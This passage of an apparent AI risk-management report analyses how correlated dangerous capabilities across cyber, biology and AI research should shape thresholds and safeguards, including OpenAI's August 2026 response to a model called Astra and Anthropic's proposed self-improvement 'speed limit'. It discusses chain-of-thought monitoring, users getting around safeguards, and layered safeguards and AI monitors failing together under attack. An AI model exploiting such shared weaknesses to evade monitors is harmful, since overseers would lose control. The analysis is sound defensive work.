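Harms can also be less than additive. A factory closed by an outbreak loses little more if a cyberattack then shuts down its machines. Attackers may have limited time and money, so a group that turns to cyberattacks may give up on other plans. In that case, a model that crosses two thresholds gives the group more options without doubling the number of attempts. Defenders may also learn from the first emergency, or already have extra staff and supplies in place when the next one begins.

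Nobody has measured which of these effects would dominate for AI misuse. Adding up the separate harms is probably accurate enough for small, frequent crimes, since these rarely strain emergency services. But when rare attacks would each use up most of a country's capacity to respond, their combined harm seems more likely to exceed the sum, at least if the attacks overlap.

### Common causes and propagation

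Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish two ways for harm to spread across domains. In a common-mode failure, one weakness causes several systems to fail under similar conditions. In propagation, the failure of one system contributes to the failure of another.

When harms simply add, correlation leaves expected harm unchanged only if the separate probabilities stay the same. A common cause doesn't change them if the 20% estimates already account for it. Propagation can change them, because one event makes another more likely. In the cascade model from the previous section, the link between an AI R&D crossing and a biological one raised the expected number of crossings from 0.71 to 0.80. If each crossing caused 1 unit of harm, expected harm would also rise from 0.71 to 0.80 units, even with simple addition.

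Assessors therefore need to know what each estimate includes. If biology experts have already accounted for the chance that AI research might speed up progress in biology, adding another term for the cascade would count it twice. If they assumed that the pace of progress would stay the same, leaving the term out would make the total too low. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend estimating each loss within the whole interacting system instead of taking it from an isolated scenario. Their general formula calculates total loss from all the disturbances together, the links between them, and society's ability to respond. It can represent containment as well as cascades, but they give no numbers for it.

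### Scoring interactions without a sum

Wisakanto and colleagues offer a more practical procedure, a workbook in which assessors write out, step by step, how a model could cause harm. Assessors give each scenario one of six severity levels and one of nine likelihood levels, and a table converts the pair into a risk level from 0 to 9.

The workbook deals with dependence in two optional parts. In one, assessors consider whether pairs of a system's features, such as a reasoning skill and knowledge of cybersecurity, together create a danger that neither would create alone. In the other, they go through a list of ways that harm can spread or grow, such as many organisations adopting the same flawed system. Any new danger becomes a separate scenario with its own severity and likelihood. Assessors with little time can use a shorter version of the procedure that leaves out both parts.

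The likelihood levels are broad, but correlation can still change which level applies. The top level covers odds from 1:1 to 1:10. An 11.3% chance of crossing both thresholds falls within that level, but if the crossings were independent, the chance would be 4%, which falls below it.

The workbook's headline result is the highest risk level in any scenario, not a sum. This prevents many minor risks from hiding a severe one, but a model with one scenario at level 6 gets the same headline result as a model with level 6 scenarios in every domain. A separate table shows how many scenarios assessors placed at each severity and likelihood, so a careful reader could tell the two models apart. The procedure reflects the risk of two harms occurring together only if assessors write a scenario for it. Wisakanto and colleagues want better ways to model correlated failures across several AI systems.

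### What remains unresolved, and the EU's Code of Practice

Other industries have methods for combining risks, but it is unclear how well they would work for AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes weighted sums, methods that explicitly account for links between risks, and a principle that allows one risk to rise if risk falls by at least as much elsewhere. The paper lists how to account for these links as an open problem with no consensus, partly because there is so little historical data.

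Ziosi and colleagues find that developers mostly judge risks one at a time and often set no criteria for whether a model's total risk is acceptable. A company could therefore accept a model's cyber and biological risks separately without considering whether it would accept both together. It is unsettled whether one unacceptable risk should make a model unacceptable overall. Financial losses, deaths, manipulation and violations of rights are also hard to put on one scale.

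Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers comply with the AI Act, a risk's potential to compound or to trigger other risks can contribute to it being systemic. Developers who follow the Code therefore have a reason to look for cascades when identifying risks.

The later stages are less clear about how to count them. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the Code lets developers express estimates as scores, matrices or probability distributions, in words or in numbers. One example pairs a range of probabilities with a range of damage in euros. A developer could fill in one such entry for cyber and another for biology without estimating the chance that both harms occur or the extra harm if they did.

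The Code also requires developers to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin should allow for improvements in the model after testing, tests that miss some of its capabilities, and safeguards that fail or that users get around. Each of these could easily affect several domains at once, so a developer that sets a separate margin for each domain may still underestimate the chance of exceeding several margins together.

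### Invented numbers and hidden assumptions

A good argument for leaving dependence out of the calculations is that the existing inputs are already uncertain. In the study of nine cyber scenarios, a panel of human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one. Language models supplied the estimates for the other eight, and one expert checked them for implausible values. Estimating how each scenario affects the others would require many more guesses. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision, particularly in comparisons across domains. Readers of a risk report might, for example, mistake a correlation of 0.7 that is based on opinion for a measured one.

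If a risk assessment gives the chance that two harms both occur, or a range for their total, leaving out the correlation between them amounts to setting it to zero. Zero is also a guess, and probably a worse one than an estimate. If the assessment gives only expected harm and the harms add, the total does not depend on the correlation. The assessment still assumes that the harms add and that one does not make the other more likely.

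Assuming independence can be pessimistic or optimistic, depending on which outcome is being assessed. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* criticises simple methods of combining safety arguments for treating the arguments as independent. Suppose a company is 95% confident that its model is safe in each of three domains. If the three judgements are independent, it should be about 86% confident that the model is safe in all of them. Without any assumption about dependence, that figure could be anywhere from 85% to 95%, so independence is close to the most pessimistic assumption. But independence also implies only a 0.0125% chance that all three judgements are wrong, when the true figure could be as high as 5%.

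Limits like these let an assessor account for dependence without inventing a correlation. In the example where two crossings together cause 4 units of harm, expected harm must be between 0.40 and 0.80. If the assessor is confident that the correlation isn't negative, the lower limit rises to 0.48. If the decision would be the same anywhere in that range, the assessor doesn't need to estimate the correlation.

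When the decision would change, assessors may need to pay more attention to the size of the combined harm than to the correlation. In the factor model, raising the correlation between abilities from 0.3 to 0.9 increases expected harm from about 0.53 to 0.70. Raising the combined harm from 2.5 units to 10, with the correlation held at 0.7, increases expected harm from 0.46 to 1.30. Governments can study combined harm without knowledge of AI models by using records of spare hospital capacity, past overlapping emergencies, and how long essential services take to recover.

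Experts' estimates of dependence would still need checking. Murray and colleagues tested one of their reviewers by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they gave the reviewer to check, and the reviewer objected to all three. This is limited evidence because it comes from one person and covers only cyber probabilities, but the test would be easy to repeat with estimates of how one harm affects another. If experts could not tell the real estimates from altered ones, assessors would do better to report only the range.

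## What correlation implies for thresholds and safeguards

A company whose model has just crossed one threshold has to decide what to do about the others, usually before it has full test results for them. It can carry on as before, start testing in every domain, tighten safeguards in every domain, or restrict the abilities most likely to create risk in other domains. The right choice depends largely on why models tend to cross these thresholds together.

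| Design | View that supports it | Nearest real example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a separate threshold for each domain | Each domain has its own obstacles | OpenAI's separate ratings for cyber, biology and AI self-improvement | A second crossing can go unnoticed until the next test in that domain |
| Test every domain after a jump in general capability | One general ability drives every domain | The EU's compute threshold | Misses a jump confined to one domain |
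| Link the thresholds, so that a crossing in one domain tightens the rules in others | General ability or a cascade | OpenAI's response to Astra in August 2026 | False alarms spread from one domain to the rest |
| Put the strictest limits on abilities that could start a cascade | One crossing helps to cause the next | Anthropic's 14-day wait before a new model helps to build others | Slows some of the most valuable uses of AI |

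### Separate thresholds

Many safeguards against misuse work in only one domain. A filter for questions about dangerous viruses doesn't stop anyone from attacking a network, and vetting security professionals doesn't prevent an epidemic. A company that added both safeguards whenever a model crossed either threshold would often inconvenience users for no benefit. For example, GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability rose sharply while its scores on the hardest biology tests barely changed, so safeguards designed for the Critical biology threshold would probably have been unnecessary.

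According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies' frameworks differ in how often they test and how large a buffer they leave below each threshold. Testing domains at different intervals is more dangerous when crossings are correlated. If a company tested for cyber every month and for biology twice a year, a model could cross both thresholds on the same day and go almost six months without the right biological safeguards. The company could fix this by testing both domains at the same time, without linking the thresholds.

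There may also be nobody responsible for assessing links between domains, which is a harder problem to fix. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria adapted mainly from other high-risk industries. The median score was 18% and the highest was 34%. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks outside their predefined categories, and a cascade from one category to another could easily be missed in the same way. The scores cover only written policies, so some companies may do more in practice.

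### A jump in general capability

General test scores take little effort to obtain and arrive early, so they make a convenient alarm. The EU's AI Act uses training compute for a similar purpose. It classifies general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations as posing systemic risk and places stricter duties on their developers, as Koessler and colleagues describe. Because this threshold is a fixed level, it no longer helps to decide which of a company's new models need extra attention once all of them exceed it. A trigger based on a jump would need a reference model and a stated increase over it.

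The distance determines how often the company has to test. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the best models improve by about 0.55 units a year, so a trigger set at 0.2 units would start a full round of tests about every four months, or every two months if progress doubled in speed. Companies could run written tests that often, but not a laboratory trial like the one by Hong and colleagues, which took eight weeks of sessions plus recruitment and analysis.

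One solution is to test in stages. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes pairing each threshold with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that a company could run in practice. In biology, for example, the model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a weapon. The company would then design screening tests that are easier to run and that any model capable of passing the limit eval should also pass. After a jump in general capability, the company could run the screening tests in every domain, and only models that passed them would need the limit evals. This would save less work in biology than elsewhere, because models already pass many of the screening tests there.

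A general trigger could also have failed in the most important case so far, because the Artificial Analysis index barely rose between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Some other tests showed a much larger improvement, but a company would have had to choose those tests in advance.

### Linked thresholds

If a model that crosses a cyber threshold is more likely to cross a biological one, a company that leaves its biology rules unchanged after a cyber crossing is ignoring evidence. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour et al., 2025) advises developers to test how capabilities interact and to leave safety margins when they set thresholds. Developers could combine the two recommendations in a linked threshold, which would widen the safety margin in one domain after a model crosses a threshold in another.

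A rule linking thresholds across domains would need few new procedures. Stelling and colleagues recommend that companies pair each indicator of risk with an indicator of how well safeguards work, so that when the first reaches a set level, the second must reach a matching one. Under a linked rule, the risk level that triggers action in biology would also depend on the latest cyber assessment.

Choosing how far to lower the threshold is difficult. On OpenAI's test of predicting how well variants of a gene therapy virus assemble, Astra scored 0.528, and the threshold for signs of Critical ability was 0.600. If the cyber crossing had lowered that threshold by a tenth, to 0.540, Astra would still have been below it. If it had lowered the threshold by an eighth, to 0.525, Astra would have crossed it solely because of the new rule, since it was no better at the task than Sol, which had scored 0.529.

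Inferring that a model has crossed an easier threshold because it crossed a harder one is safer than the reverse. A Critical crossing in one domain is therefore a good reason to doubt a "below High" verdict in another, but a poor reason to assume that the model is Critical there too. A company could also apply the linked rule when it discovers that a test missed a crossing.

Linked thresholds also give companies a reason not to admit the first crossing, since declaring a cyber crossing, for example, could bring stricter rules for biology and AI research. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, and that it is unclear who has the final say. A company with that much discretion could avoid the extra rules by judging the cyber evidence inconclusive. Outside evaluators with access to the evidence would make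 this harder.

### What OpenAI did in August 2026

OpenAI's response to Astra shows how a company can tighten security across domains without changing any thresholds. OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability, a conclusion it had reached the night before. Several of the controls it introduced protected the whole model:

- stronger protection and encryption for the weights
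- isolated environments for testing and restricted access to networks and tools
- monitoring of every use of Astra as an agent, including during training and evaluation

The monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, and alert security staff, who can interrupt a dangerous action. These controls and the pause in internal work would help whatever the danger was. Encryption makes the weights harder to steal whether the thief wants to attack a bank or make a biological weapon, so OpenAI's response to a cyber finding also reduced biological risk.

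Many of the safeguards that OpenAI added before release were specific to cyber. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the rules on hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also made Astra more cautious with accounts it considered higher risk, and at first limited advanced security work to a small group of testers. These measures would do little to stop someone asking for help with a biological virus. OpenAI announced no change to its biological thresholds in response to the cyber finding.

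This division seems sensible, because the protection of a model's weights should depend on its most dangerous ability, while filters can follow the evidence in each domain. OpenAI was also right to act before it was sure that Astra had reached Critical. It didn't confirm this until 1 September, and if it had waited, people inside the company would have used the model under weaker controls for more than three weeks.

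But this decision covered one model at one company. Astra's hacking ability also matters to other developers, because someone who got past its safeguards could use it to attack them. Stelling and colleagues note that companies may need to update their safeguards when outside threats change, even if their own models stay the same. A rule that ties weight security to cyber capability should therefore be triggered when a competitor's model crosses the cyber threshold, as well as when the company's own model does.

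### Limits on abilities that could start a cascade

Some developers already acknowledge in their frameworks that AI R&D ability can increase other risks. Amazon warns in its framework, quoted in *Unmitigated?* (2026), that automated AI R&D could speed up the development of models with greater cyber and weapons risks. In its framework, as Stelling and colleagues quote it, Google DeepMind treats AI R&D ability as a risk factor across domains because it may enhance other dangerous capabilities. If this is right, one limit on AI research could reduce risk in several domains, including ones nobody has thought to test.

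Karnofsky similarly proposes a threshold for AI R&D instead of one for each field, because an AI system that could do research on its own might be dangerous in many fields. This would save a lot of testing. Biology and cyber would keep their own thresholds, which is useful because OpenAI's models crossed the AI R&D threshold after the other two.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made the most developed proposal for limiting AI's role in AI research. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies should slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing harm can keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement (the use of AI models to build better ones).

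The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future frontier models. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, Amodei argues that even a limited delay prevents a company from immediately using a new model to work on its successor.

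Such a wait would probably not postpone other crossings by much. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. A 60-to-90-day wait starting in January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI R&D by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. The estimates for the longer wait generously assume that it applies to every small improvement in a model. Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps.

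The simple cascade model described earlier supports the same conclusion. If the company waited 75 days after the AI R&D crossing before using its AI model in research, the chance of a biological crossing within three years would fall only from 34.9% to 34.0%. Repeating the wait for each new AI model would have a larger effect, but most of the benefit would have to come from what the company did during the wait.

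A company could use a delay to test the new model in other domains and to improve security. The sessions in the trial by Hong and colleagues would fit into a 60-day delay but not a 14-day one. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, which Lifland estimates would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. But The Straits Times reports that the postponement helped Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. If some of those issues could have helped someone steal model weights, fixing them may have reduced risk in every domain more than the delay itself did.

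People who think the threshold crossings have a common cause will expect a waiting period to help less. Lifland, who takes the danger of acceleration very seriously, also thinks the proposed wait is too short and would prefer to limit the compute that companies use for AI R&D. Compute limits would work under the common-cause view too, because they slow progress whether humans or AI systems do the research.

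A waiting period also doesn't address hacking ability that threatens model weights, because an attacker doesn't need to train a new model. Restricting who can use the strongest hacking abilities would help, but it would also take those abilities away from defenders. An alternative is to make weight security a condition of release. Before offering a model that can break into well-defended systems, a company would have to show that the model could not break into the company's own systems. This test is demanding, but the company already has the model and systems needed to run it.

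### Safeguards that fail together

Companies often use several safeguards so that one can stop what another misses. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much this depends on the safeguards failing independently. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail in only one case in ten billion if their failures were independent, but in one case in ten if they always failed together. After comparing seven techniques for making AI systems behave safely, Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of the conditions in which they might fail.

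Engineers in the nuclear industry have a simple way to estimate what happens between these extremes. Karl Fleming introduced the beta-factor model in *A Reliability Model for Common Mode Failures in Redundant Safety Systems* (1975). It divides the failures of each component into independent ones and shared ones, which disable all the components at once. If Q is the chance that a component fails and β is the fraction of its failures that are shared, the chance that two components both fail is

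βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

The first term is the chance of a shared failure, and the second is the chance that both components fail for separate reasons. If Q is 1% and β is a tenth, the first term is 0.1% and the second is about 0.008%, for a total of about 0.11%. That is about eleven times the 0.01% chance of a joint failure if the components were independent.

| Share of failures that are shared (β) | Two safeguards both fail | Three safeguards all fail |
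|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 2% | 0.030% | 0.020% |
| 10% | 0.108% | 0.100% |
| 50% | 0.503% | 0.500% |

When safeguards share 10% of their failures, adding a third hardly helps. Reducing the shared fraction to 2% helps far more, even with only two safeguards. A less reliable safeguard can also be the better choice if it fails for different reasons. A second safeguard that failed 3% of the time but shared no causes of failure with the first would reduce the chance of both failing to 0.03%. Dung and Mai similarly think research should often favour techniques that fail for different reasons over techniques that fail less often.

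The model also applies to safeguards in different domains, such as a biology filter and a cyber filter that depend on the same software. If each filter fails 1% of the time and a tenth of those failures have a shared cause (β = 0.1), both domains are exposed at once 0.11% of the time, compared with 0.01% if the filters failed independently. If harms in both domains together would be worse than the sum of the separate harms, the company should pay particular attention to what the filters have in common.

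A single fault can disable several safeguards at once, as when one at Anthropic removed both its contractors' biology filters and the record of flagged conversations. Safeguards could also share a login system, a set of training examples, or an underlying AI model. The last may become more of a problem as models improve. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which examines the use of AI to write, defend and test software, cites evidence that the errors of different models become more correlated as capability rises. A company that uses one AI model to monitor another should therefore not assume that the monitor will detect what the first model misses.

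AI developers have little basis for choosing a value of β. Nuclear operators can estimate it from records of failed pumps and valves, but AI safeguards face attackers who will deliberately look for weaknesses the safeguards share. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven layered safeguards on two older open models and found that the layers did not fail independently. Together, they stopped fewer attacks than separate measurements of each layer implied. Companies should therefore test their safeguards together, and they could start by listing the components that several safeguards rely on.

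### False alarms and late discoveries

Extra safeguards can disrupt legitimate work even when they prevent misuse. OpenAI expected Astra's protections to cause more friction than it ultimately intends, and warned that they might slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks and tasks with no apparent connection to cybersecurity. A biologist running a long data analysis could therefore lose time to safeguards added because the model can hack. Adding safeguards in more domains would cause more interruptions, and these can add up faster than a company expects. Alotaibi and Ahmed's full set of safeguards blocked 83% of harmless test requests, when separate measurements had implied 60%. Commercial systems presumably do much better, but their developers also need to measure the combined effect.

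Karnofsky's criterion for a threshold is that the safeguards it triggers should prevent more expected harm than they cause, counting the benefits people lose through delays and restrictions. The same criterion can help decide whether crossing a threshold in one domain should trigger safeguards in another. Suppose extra biology safeguards would cause 1 unit of harm, and discovering a biological crossing late would cause 4 units, all of which the safeguards would prevent. The safeguards are worth having if the chance of a biological crossing is above 25%. In the factor model with a correlation of 0.7, that chance is 20% before a cyber crossing and 56% after it, so the cyber crossing should change the company's decision. The safeguards would be unnecessary in 44% of such cases, but on average they would still prevent more harm than they cause.

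The exact correlation matters less than one might expect. If it were 0.3 instead of 0.7, the chance after a cyber crossing would be 33%, still above the 25% needed to justify the safeguards. But if the safeguards prevented only half the loss, the company would need a chance above 50%, and the weaker correlation would no longer justify them. A company unsure about the correlation might learn more by checking how well its safeguards work.

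General test scores can also make the link unnecessary. In the Bayesian network described earlier, a model with high general ability had a 50% chance of a biological crossing before the cyber result was known, and 60% afterwards. The first figure was already above 25%, so the company should have added the safeguards without waiting for the cyber result. Linked thresholds are most useful when a crossing reveals something that general scores missed, as Astra's may have done.

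The harm from a late discovery depends heavily on how the developer releases the model. A developer that offers the model through an online service can add a filter as soon as it learns of a second crossing, which limits the harm to what happened in the meantime. Once it has published the weights, it can't add a filter to them. If a late discovery would do 100 units of harm instead of 4, a 1% chance of a crossing would justify precautions. Developers should therefore finish testing in every domain before publishing weights, even if a link between the domains seems unlikely.

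Testing costs much less than most safeguards, so it is justified even without a strong correlation. Suppose an accurate biology test costs 0.05 units, and the chance that a model has crossed the biology threshold is 20%, with no cyber result to raise that estimate. Without testing or safeguards, the average loss is 0.8 units. If the company tests and adds safeguards only when it finds a crossing, the average cost is 0.25 units. The company should test every major model in both biology and cyber, and use correlation mainly to decide what to do until the results arrive.

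Temporary safeguards would reduce the burden of false alarms. After a model crosses a cyber threshold, a company could tighten its biology filters for the eight weeks or so that a laboratory trial takes, then relax them if the results were reassuring. However, biology tests seldom provide enough reassurance to end a precaution, and OpenAI's High rating in biology is still precautionary.
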